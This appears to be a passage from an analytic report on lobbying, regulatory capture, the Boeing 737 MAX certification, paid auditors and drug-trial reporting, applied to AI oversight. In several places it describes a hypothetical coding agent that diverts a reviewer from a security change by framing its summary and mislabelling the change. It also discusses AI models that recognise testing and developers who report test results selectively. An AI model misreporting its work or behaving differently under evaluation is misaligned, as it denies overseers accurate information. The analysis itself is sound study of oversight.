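*What Happens After the Alarm?* (Hall and Miler, 2008) tested the theory on legislators acting as overseers. In late 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed stricter limits on smog and soot. Members of the House Commerce Committee, which oversees the agency's clean-air rules, could attack or defend the proposal in hearings and letters. To do that credibly, they had to master difficult science that the agency knew far better than they did.

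Hall and Miler counted the substantive points that each of the 51 members made in five hearings and in letters to the EPA. Individual members made as many as 40 points against the proposal and as many as 22 in favour. Hall and Miler also interviewed 15 of the main lobbyists, six for the rule and nine against it, about how often they had been in touch with each member's office. The researchers classified members as allies, undecided or opponents using private ratings that the health and environmental groups had compiled more than a month before the lobbying began, so the lobbying cannot have influenced the ratings.

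| | Health and environmental groups | Industry groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with allies, compared with undecided members | More than 2 to 1 | More than 3 to 1 |
| Contacts with allies, compared with opponents | More than 4 to 1 | Almost 6 to 1 |
| Estimated points made by an ally with no contacts | About 1 | About 2.5 |
| Estimated points made by an ally with 30 contacts | Almost 4 | About 4 |

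The health and environmental groups therefore got about twice as much extra effort as industry did from each of the first 30 contacts. Industry's advantage was that it made roughly twice as many contacts in all, and an ally with 80 industry contacts made an estimated ten more points than an ally with none. Neither side had a detectable effect on undecided members or opponents. Campaign money had no detectable effect either, although more than half of the committee had received at least $30,000 from groups opposed to the rule.

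The interviews are consistent with this account. Lobbyists described assembling data, making research understandable and drafting questions for hearings. One recalled "panic calls" from young staffers who needed a question for their member to ask.

Lobbyists may simply help the members who were going to be active anyway. Hall and Miler tested for this statistically and found no sign of it. But their tests need factors that affect a member's activity only through lobbying, and one factor they used was earlier news coverage of the member on clean air, which could easily reflect the member's own interest. Lobbyists may also remember more contacts with members who spoke up. The study is good evidence that help and effort were correlated, but it covers only 51 legislators and one unusually prominent rule, so it is weaker evidence of how much effort the help caused.

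The extra effort did not stop the rule. President Clinton approved it in June 1997, and industry eventually lost its challenge in the Supreme Court, as Hall and Miler note in an earlier draft, *Lobbying for the Public Interest* (2001).

Overseers sometimes prompt a subsidy themselves. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (Ellis and Groll, 2019) models a policymaker and a lobby who can each gather information and contribute to the cost of making policy. In the model, lobbyists choose subsidies strategically, but policymakers also induce them, and either side can gain from being short of resources. For example, a legislator who clearly cannot afford to study a reform may leave an interested group to choose between paying for the study and losing the reform. Interviews and a survey in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, show that congressional staff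 ask stakeholders for their opinions as well as responding to what arrives. A regulator that expects companies to supply the analysis has less reason to hire its own analysts, and its dependence on the companies may then look like a simple lack of money.

### What officials come to believe and write

The subsidy theory takes a legislator's beliefs as fixed, but information from lobbyists may change them too. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed the most senior aides in congressional offices in August 2016. They asked what share of the member's constituents would agree with each of five policies, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion polls. Only 9.6% responded, giving a sample of 101 aides from 91 offices.

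More than 80% of these aides called their constituents' opinions or messages extremely or very important to the advice they gave. Yet 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon emissions. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups, relative to unions and other liberal membership groups, made larger errors.

That last finding is a correlation, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues call such results "at best suggestive". An aide who already thinks the voters are conservative may seek out conservative groups. Aides' own opinions also predicted their errors. Because most of the business groups in the survey were conservative, the data cannot separate the effect of business from the effect of ideology.

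The survey also contained two experiments. In one, half of the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative or a staffer from the other party, and said how many of them had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. Aides gave only a total, so they could count the contributor without having to admit it directly. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which implies that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from a contributor. Because there were so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to nearly all aides. Only the list was randomly assigned, so the result measures what aides report about themselves and cannot show that contributors caused the errors about public opinion.

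In the other experiment, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides to imagine letters about a pending bill and randomly varied the letters' senders, number and similarity of wording. Aides were more likely to see letters as representative of their constituents when the letters came from businesses than when they came from ordinary constituents. This is causal evidence that the source of a message affects how officials interpret it, although the letters were imaginary.

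Legislative staff do not always use free information. PoliSciData's *Beyond the Dashboard* describes two field experiments in which researchers invited staff to look at accurate polling on their constituents' views, and few did. A speech written by a lobbyist saves an aide work she already has to do, whereas a page of polling gives her something extra to read.

The most complete subsidy is a model bill, which an interest group writes in full and a legislator only has to introduce. In 2019 *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million bills with known models by computer and found that, over eight years, legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models. More than 2,100 of these had become law. In 2014 Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that state legislators with less experience and fewer staff relied more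 on models from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-backed conservative group, as one would expect if model bills save labour. Copied text shows where a bill's wording came from, but the legislator might have written a similar bill without help.

An information subsidy can also pass through a third party. Before US federal agencies finalise a rule, they publish a draft and invite comments. They may discount what a company tells them about its own costs, but give more weight to a charity or research group that agrees with the company. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from large companies' foundations. They found three patterns:

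- A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company in the year after receiving a grant from it.
- Its comment was closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments on the same rule were.
- When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment.

The first two results hold when Bertrand and colleagues compare the same company and nonprofit at different times, so a lasting similarity of interests cannot explain them. They still do not prove that grants change what nonprofits write, because a company might give money just when a nonprofit happens to agree with it about a coming rule. Bertrand and colleagues point out that this explanation would require such precise timing even within narrow policy areas. The third result is weaker evidence of influence, because companies may recruit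 allies for arguments that agencies were already likely to take up.

Even the more innocent explanation can leave the agency misinformed. Suppose five nonprofits sincerely support a rule and five sincerely oppose it, but none can afford to write a comment. A company gives grants to the five that agree with it. The agency then receives five honest comments, all on the company's side. If it doesn't know about the grants, it will take this for independent agreement. Companies seem to understand the benefit of appearing uninvolved. Bertrand and colleagues cite a leaked email about funding advocates for a pesticide, in which an executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background".

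### The case for informational lobbying

Much of what lobbyists supply is expertise. Legislators cannot study every matter that affects their constituents, and a specialist can explain in half an hour what would take them hours to read. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists therefore help legislators represent people better. They also think deception is uncommon, because groups' positions are public and a lobbyist caught lying can lose access. In the fight over the clean-air rule, a few poorly funded health and environmental groups helped their allies defend it against a much richer industry.

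However, the subsidies are very unequal. According to de Figueiredo and Richter, corporations and trade associations account for over 84% of interest group spending on lobbying the US federal government, and ideological membership groups for 2%. Even if every lobbyist told the truth, legislators would still get far more help with some issues than with others.

A subtler defence is that lobbying informs legislators because it is expensive. Suppose the developer from the cheap-talk example, who wants the regulator's decision to be 0.1 higher than its system's reliability, can spend money on studies and staff where the regulator can see it. The regulator takes higher spending as a sign of higher reliability. The developer's loss is the squared distance between the decision and its ideal, so raising the regulator's estimate slightly above the truth reduces that loss at a rate of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2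 per unit. If each unit of apparent reliability also costs 0.2 in spending, the developer doesn't benefit from exaggerating. A developer whose system has reliability 0.5 spends 0.10 and loses 0.01 from the decision, for a total of 0.11. If it spent enough to pass for 0.6, it would get its ideal decision but spend 0.12.

The regulator now learns the exact truth, whereas cheap talk allowed only "low" and "high". This raises the developer's average loss from 0.041 under cheap talk to 0.11.

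De Figueiredo and Cameron (2019), in *Endogenous Cost Lobbying*, tested models of this kind on more than 50,000 records of annual lobbying spending in 12 US states. Their central prediction was that a group must spend more to be believed when the government's aims are further from its own. They treated companies as closer to Republicans and unions as closer to Democrats. When full control of a state's government passed from a group's preferred party to the other, the group's lobbying spending rose by about 30%, or by 73% when they analysed year-to-year changes. Nine of their ten predictions held. One of the nine was that groups in states that set budgets every two years and can hardly change policy in between would spend twice as much in budget years as groups in states with annual budgets. The estimate was 82% more, which is statistically indistinguishable from double.

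Getting these predictions right is impressive, but the data only cover what groups spent and cannot show whether legislators learned anything true. A company might spend more under a hostile government because it has more to lose. De Figueiredo and Cameron also acknowledge that some results, such as higher spending in budget years, could arise because issues are more prominent then. The results are also consistent with the subsidy theory, since a group facing a hostile legislature could be spending the extra money on helping its remaining allies.

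### Free summaries from an AI system or its developer

The effect on effort applies readily to AI. Suppose the coding agent at the booking company adds charts of page speeds to its summary, along with a script that repeats the measurements. Checking the speeds now takes the reviewer ten minutes, while working out the consequences of the login change would take two hours. She may spend her morning on speed even though she cares more about security. The agent can draw her attention away from logins without misleading her about them, just by making another question easier to investigate. A developer could do the same to a regulator by supplying excellent data and tools for the risks the developer handles well. The reviewer can partly protect herself by deciding how to divide her morning before she opens the summary.

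Hidden ties can mislead AI regulators too. Outside researchers who depend on a developer for funding, computing time or early access may be sincere when they praise its safety work, but a regulator that doesn't know about the support will count their opinion as independent confirmation. It also won't hear from researchers the developer chose not to support.

The reasons for trusting a friendly lobbyist apply much less well to an agent that reports on its own work. Legislators choose helpers whose aims they share, and they can judge those aims from years of public statements. The agent's reviewer has no such record of what training has led the agent to favour. On the EPA's clean-air rule, committee members also got help from people outside the agency, and lobbyists on both sides were working hard. An agent's summary of its own work is more like an EPA briefing on its own rule to committee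 members who hear from no lobbyists.

Cost is also a poor guide to what an AI system knows. A lobby pays for the long studies it commissions, but an agent can write fifty polished pages at its user's expense, so the length and polish of its report are weak evidence that the contents are true. A developer's spending could still be informative, but only if high spending is worth less to a developer whose system is unreliable. A developer that wants approval whether or not its system is safe gains as much from an expensive show of safety as a careful competitor does.

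## Regulators who see an industry through its own information

A legislator hears from many industries, whereas a regulator may deal with the same companies for decades and learn most of what it knows about them from their own filings, briefings and staff. This can lead to what is usually called *regulatory capture*, a term people apply to everything from bribery to friendly lunches.

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, when he argued that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can do things for companies that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. An established trade might ask for strict licensing, for example, and present it as consumer protection. Politicians grant the favour in return for votes and money. Stigler's theory applies even if the regulator understands the industry perfectly.

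Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, partly because they thought scholars diagnosed capture too easily. By their definition, regulation is captured when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry wanted this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. They also distinguish weak capture, in which regulation still does more good than harm but less good than it should, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation.

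Suppose an AI developer wants a regulator to drop a safety test. The episode counts towards capture if the test is good and the developer gets it dropped by showing the regulator only the few runs that gave odd results. It doesn't count if the developer shows that the results really are random, because the public loses nothing when the test is dropped. It also doesn't count if the regulator drops a good test because its own budget has shrunk, since the developer did nothing to cause the public's loss.

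### Hiding, flooding and a shared outlook

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled capture in 1991 as a problem of hidden information. A firm knows its own costs, the legislature does not, and an agency sometimes finds out. Suppose a unit costs the firm either $60 or $100, and the legislature, not knowing which, allows a price of $100 so that the firm can stay in business either way. A low-cost firm then makes $40 on every unit. If the agency discovers the true cost, the firm will pay up to $40 a unit to keep the agency quiet. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for what it reports, or by choosing pricing rules that make the secret less valuable. In practice, a firm can often hide its costs from the agency too, so it may not need to buy the agency's silence.

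The law professor Wendy Wagner described nearly the opposite problem in 2010 and called it *information capture*. US agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a draft rule, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. Because commenters don't have to be brief, a company can send thousands of pages of accurate and relevant material that the agency's staff must work through and that groups with less money cannot afford to follow.

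In James Kwak's *cultural capture*, regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially. This requires neither secret information nor a large volume of it. Kwak had in mind financial regulation in the years before the 2008 crisis. Carpenter and Moss's test is hardest to apply to this form of capture, because a regulator can absorb an industry's assumptions without anyone in the industry having planned it.

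The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that complexity favours the regulated industry even if companies neither hide information nor flood the agency with it. An agency can work out for itself what a rule would do in a simple field, but in a complex one, most of the people with that knowledge work for the industry or trained there. The agency must either accept rules closer to what the companies want, to benefit from their knowledge, or regulate in ignorance. A legislature that foresees this may decide not to regulate at all, which may also suit the companies.

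Complexity also changes who can take part. Suppose each technical question costs $10,000 to analyse. If a rule raises ten questions, a charity with $100,000 and a trade association can both study all of them. If it raises 200, the association can spend $2 million to protect a much larger sum, but the charity can still study only ten.

### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

The EPA's 1996 proposal on smog and soot was famous enough for health and environmental groups to organise around it. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 EPA rules that drew much less attention, all of them technical standards for industrial emissions of toxic air pollutants. They counted contacts from the time the EPA began work on each rule, well before it published a draft for comment.

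| Average for each rule | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the draft | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the published draft | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

Before the draft, industry also exchanged an average of 86 written communications with the EPA prompted by the agency's formal requests for information. State regulators had nine informal contacts per rule.

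The EPA had sensible reasons for encouraging early contact with industry. Wagner and colleagues quote an official who said that without industry's help the agency would write ridiculous rules because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating." They also quote a company official who spent about nine months leading work on a 300-page draft regulation based on his company's practices. He gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started, and he said it had a tremendous impact. This was an information subsidy on the scale of a model bill, and the agency received it before the public had any draft to comment on.

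Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them after the comment period. Of those changes, 83% weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

The counts of contacts are the strongest part of the study, although they depend on what the EPA chose to log. The evidence on influence is weaker. The EPA seldom named the companies behind a comment, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that changes that weakened a rule came from industry and changes that strengthened one came from public-interest groups. The researchers could not tell large changes from small ones, and their coders often disagreed, especially about changes in the public interest. They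 also note that the EPA may propose very strict rules because it expects industry to push back.

The study shows that on these rules the EPA formed its first ideas in conversation with one side, and that it had already chosen its categories and thresholds by the time anyone else could comment. The study doesn't establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because a change that weakens a rule may remove a requirement that no factory could meet, and counting changes doesn't separate these cases from real losses to public health.

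### What Boeing told the regulator about the 737 MAX

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The most detailed account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

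The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In both crashes, a false reading activated MCAS repeatedly until the pilots could no longer recover.

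Boeing had a strong reason to make the MAX seem familiar. If the FAA had required pilots of the previous 737 to train for the MAX in a simulator, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane. Southwest had 200 on firm order and options on 191 more.

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising that it was a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact." They decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that earlier 737s already had. That description was technically true, because MCAS is part of the speed trim system, but it framed a new function as an addition to an old one. The coding agent at the booking company did much the same when it listed a security change under "Convenience".

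Boeing denies hiding anything, and told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing did not hide the software's existence, but replied that the 2013 meeting had been about how to present it. The presentation seems to have worked. In a passage the committee quotes, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings described MCAS as a modification to Speed Trim that would activate only under limited conditions. The FAA therefore did not make MCAS a focus of its review.

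### How the description fell behind the design

In March 2016, after problems in flight tests, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser and let it act at lower speeds. The inspector general found that Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). FAA flight-test staff knew about the change. But Courthouse News reports that the certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general they had not known about it.

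Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing said the software operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA.

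Boeing also had two alarming results that the FAA never received. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, while federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four. He judged the outcome "catastrophic". At least six internal Boeing documents mentioned this result between 2015 and 2018. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* describes a separate analysis that rated the failure of an angle sensor as potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was unlikely. Boeing treated that analysis as an internal document, and the rules did not require it to submit either result.

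Unravelling could not have helped here, because the FAA's certification engineers did not know there was a new design to ask about. An outside evaluator would be in the same position if an AI developer changed a model after the evaluator tested it and did not update the model's description.

Some of what Boeing failed to tell the FAA was also unknown to Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign. When he approved it, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He told investigators that he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers.

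### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA did not have enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegated much of the work to *authorised representatives*, Boeing employees who checked on the agency's behalf that designs met its requirements. Boeing paid them, and their colleagues had designed the systems they checked.

The House committee documented four instances on the MAX programme in which representatives failed to look after the FAA's interests. One representative agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. At least four knew of the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns within Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems that later contributed to both crashes. Colleagues discounted these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on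 to the FAA.

Not all of this broke a rule, but the representatives were the FAA's best chance of hearing about problems from someone who understood the design. They worked for Boeing, as did the people who withheld information from the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

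### Whether Boeing had captured the FAA

The official verdicts differ. The House committee's staff blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". Two senior Republicans on the committee said in a joint statement (AJOT, *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*) that the FAA had followed its process at the time but had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. The first report by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020) set out a timeline and made no recommendations. A later OIG audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The audit also found that the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

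Boeing mostly hid and framed information, with little sign of flooding. An international panel of aviation authorities, which the House committee quotes, found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments that went to disconnected groups, so nobody could easily see what the whole system did. Fragmented information can obscure a system as too much information can, but the panel did not say that Boeing intended the fragmentation.

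There is also some evidence that the FAA shared the industry's outlook. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, in one case over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, many said their leaders were too concerned with the industry's business goals.

The results on Carpenter and Moss's test are mixed. The public interest in preventing airliner crashes is unusually clear. The 2013 minutes are rare written evidence of intent, and Boeing acted on the plan. The international panel thought that if FAA staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. So the staff's lack of understanding plausibly weakened the review.

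The evidence is weaker for the 2016 redesign, the worst gap in the FAA's knowledge, because no document shows that Boeing meant to keep the FAA's engineers from learning about it. A single aircraft, even with the lightning dispute, is also weak evidence of a consistent pattern. The framing of MCAS meets most of the test for weak capture, but the MAX case isn't enough to show that the whole agency was captured. Strong capture is implausible, since few people would feel safer flying with no aviation regulator.

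However, the inspector general's finding may be more worrying for an overseer than the charge of capture, because much of the failure happened while everybody was following the rules. Those rules let Boeing decide what was new enough to mention, and removing corruption would not change them.

### Capture in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, academia and civil society about industry's influence on AI policy, mainly in the United States. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They use "information capture" more broadly than Wagner does, to cover setting the agenda, managing information and overloading officials with it.

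Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Interviewees said that companies promote their own safety policies as a model for regulation and choose the measures by which others judge their products. One complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main goal of AI ethics, when it is a tiny part of the problem. Another said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with an army that produces all the statistics.

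Information management came up in nine interviews. Examples included OpenAI disclosing less about its model GPT-4 than about earlier models, and companies selectively publicizing responsible uses of AI. Only one interviewee mentioned overload. The interviews took place in early 2024, when the United States had no rules specifically for general-purpose AI to enforce. If overload works best where an agency has a legal duty to answer what it receives, that could explain why it rarely came up.

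Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed Stigler's version of capture, in which an industry uses regulation to hold back competitors.

These numbers are counts of interviews, so they measure what experts notice and worry about. Wei and colleagues showed the interviewees a table of mechanisms and asked which were most relevant, which makes the listed mechanisms easier to name. Agenda-setting is also easier to observe than information management, since outside experts can't report what has been successfully hidden from them.

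Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were trying to shape public debate and evading existing laws or straining their interpretation. The most frequent argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

The paper states that the study does not seek to measure how much capture occurs, and its sample could not support such a measurement. Twenty-five of the 100 articles came from a collection that other researchers had chosen because they concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the result depends heavily on which articles are chosen. Labelling the articles also took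 a lot of judgment. Two people read each one, and before discussing their labels they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. They settled their differences afterwards.

Many of the 27 mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that ignores copyright law has broken a rule, but it hasn't necessarily changed the rule or how officials enforce it. Hyping a product or complaining of unfair treatment might or might not influence a regulator. The list is a useful guide to where to look for capture, but it gives much less support to the claim by Birhane and colleagues that the public should treat capture of AI regulation as an emergency.

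Wei and colleagues are more cautious and warn that accusations of capture can be premature while regulation is still being debated. Most of their interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, although many were concerned about its influence. Companies also accuse their rivals of seeking capture when it suits them, and such an accusation can be a way to discredit a good rule. Regulators need what companies know, and a policy that a company likes may still be right.

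The strict test is also hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest requires. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for regulation. In aviation, a crash eventually gives everyone the same evidence that something was wrong. With AI, regulators may get their idea of which risks are serious from developers, and they then have no independent standard for judging whether policy has moved away from the public interest.

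A lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that companies have not captured AI policy. After two fatal crashes, the House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews to work out what Boeing had told the FAA. Researchers who rely on news reports and outside experts would probably not find an AI company's equivalent of the 2013 minutes, even if one existed.

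## Tests chosen, designed or paid for by the party tested

Boeing paid the employees who checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and it decided which of its analyses the FAA would receive. A party being tested can have the power to choose the tester, pay the tester, design the test, and decide which results others see. An AI developer that evaluates its own model has all four powers. Most of the good evidence on the effects of each of these powers comes from older industries, where researchers have been able to repeat the tests or read the regulator's files.

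### Choosing and paying the auditor

Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution on three visits a year and reports to the state regulator. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although taking the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably reporting many readings they had never taken.

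Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants, picked about half at random, and made four changes for those plants over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
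- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers re-measured pollution at some of these plants too. Auditors had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had also reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

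The new arrangement cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the change was not due to better auditors.

Pollution itself also fell. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions. The size of this fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons for thinking the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

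Because the same plants received all four measures, the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-measurement and accuracy bonuses. Duflo and colleagues think the measures depend on one another. Re-measurement would do little if auditors still needed a lenient reputation to get hired, and higher pay would do little if a plant could secretly pay the auditor more. The bonuses may have had an effect of their own, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, and something else may have changed at the same time.

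The experiment is therefore strong evidence for taking both powers away from the plant and checking the auditor's work together, but weak evidence for doing only one. If a neutral body assigned evaluators to AI developers but nobody repeated any of the evaluators' tests, the arrangement would copy only part of what worked in Gujarat.

Credit ratings provide some evidence on the effect of payment alone. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

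In Gujarat, the audit rules set what to measure and the limits, so the plants did not design their own test. But they knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day. AI models that recognise when they are being tested have a similar advantage.

### Drug trials that companies design and report

A drug company that sponsors a trial can influence what the trial asks as well as what it finds. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, Cochrane, 2017) pooled the findings of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked, so if 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions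 matched their results less often.

The usual signs of poor method did not explain the difference. Random assignment of patients to treatments and later follow-up were about as good in sponsored studies as in other studies, and blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment) was better.

But a sponsor can run a careful trial and still choose a question that favors its product. Suppose a company compares its new painkiller with half the usual dose of an older one. It could run the trial flawlessly, report every result, and still give doctors the wrong idea about which drug to prescribe. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways the reviewers think sponsors can influence a study, including question framing, design, analysis, selective reporting and "spin".

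These comparisons are observational, and companies may mainly sponsor trials of products they have good reason to expect to work. That could explain the favourable results without any bias. It does not explain why the conclusions fit the results less well, although that finding comes from only six papers.

The evidence on publication is more direct, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its own record of trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them.

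| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published, in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when 51% were. The drugs also seemed about a third more effective than they were. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo on the outcome the researchers had planned to measure. The articles highlighted a different, favourable outcome, and nine of them left out the planned one.

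Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them, but the evidence that reached doctors was equally distorted in either case.

### What a regulator can do with raw data

The FDA avoided this distortion because companies had to register every trial they meant to use in an application, state in advance how they would collect and analyse the data, report the results by those methods, and hand over the raw data for the FDA's statisticians to reanalyse.

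Registration stops a company from pretending that a failed trial never took place. In the models of disclosure, companies can withhold bad results because outsiders don't know whether there was a trial. A plan made in advance makes it possible to see whether the company switched to a more flattering outcome. With the raw data, the regulator can check the arithmetic and investigate questions that the company did not.

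Suppose an AI developer runs 500 test conversations, 400 short and 100 long, to see whether its model will give dangerous advice. Sixty of them crash. The model gives dangerous advice in 22 of the other 440, and the developer reports a failure rate of 5%. A regulator with the full records finds that 40 of the crashes were in long conversations. The model gave dangerous advice in 12 of the 60 long conversations that finished, a failure rate of 20%, which the developer's overall figure, though accurate, did not show.

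Reanalysis weakens the tested party's power over results much more than its power over design, because the regulator cannot reanalyse a test that nobody ran. If all 500 conversations were in English, the records contain nothing about how the model behaves in Hindi. Similarly, the drug company with the painkiller can hand over perfect data and still have run only the comparison that suited it.

A regulator may also keep what it learns to itself. The FDA knew about the failed antidepressant trials while doctors were reading the journals. For eight of the 12 drugs, Turner's team used paper copies of FDA documents that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

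Publication has since improved. New rules, introduced between the older and newer drugs, required companies to register trials publicly and report their results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the trials without positive results, up from 11%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effects had halved. The new rules may well have helped, but four drugs are too few to be sure. None of the five negative trials of one of these drugs, vilazodone, had appeared in a journal.

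### Private tries on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers do not choose the voters or write the prompts, so their main remaining power is over which results are published.

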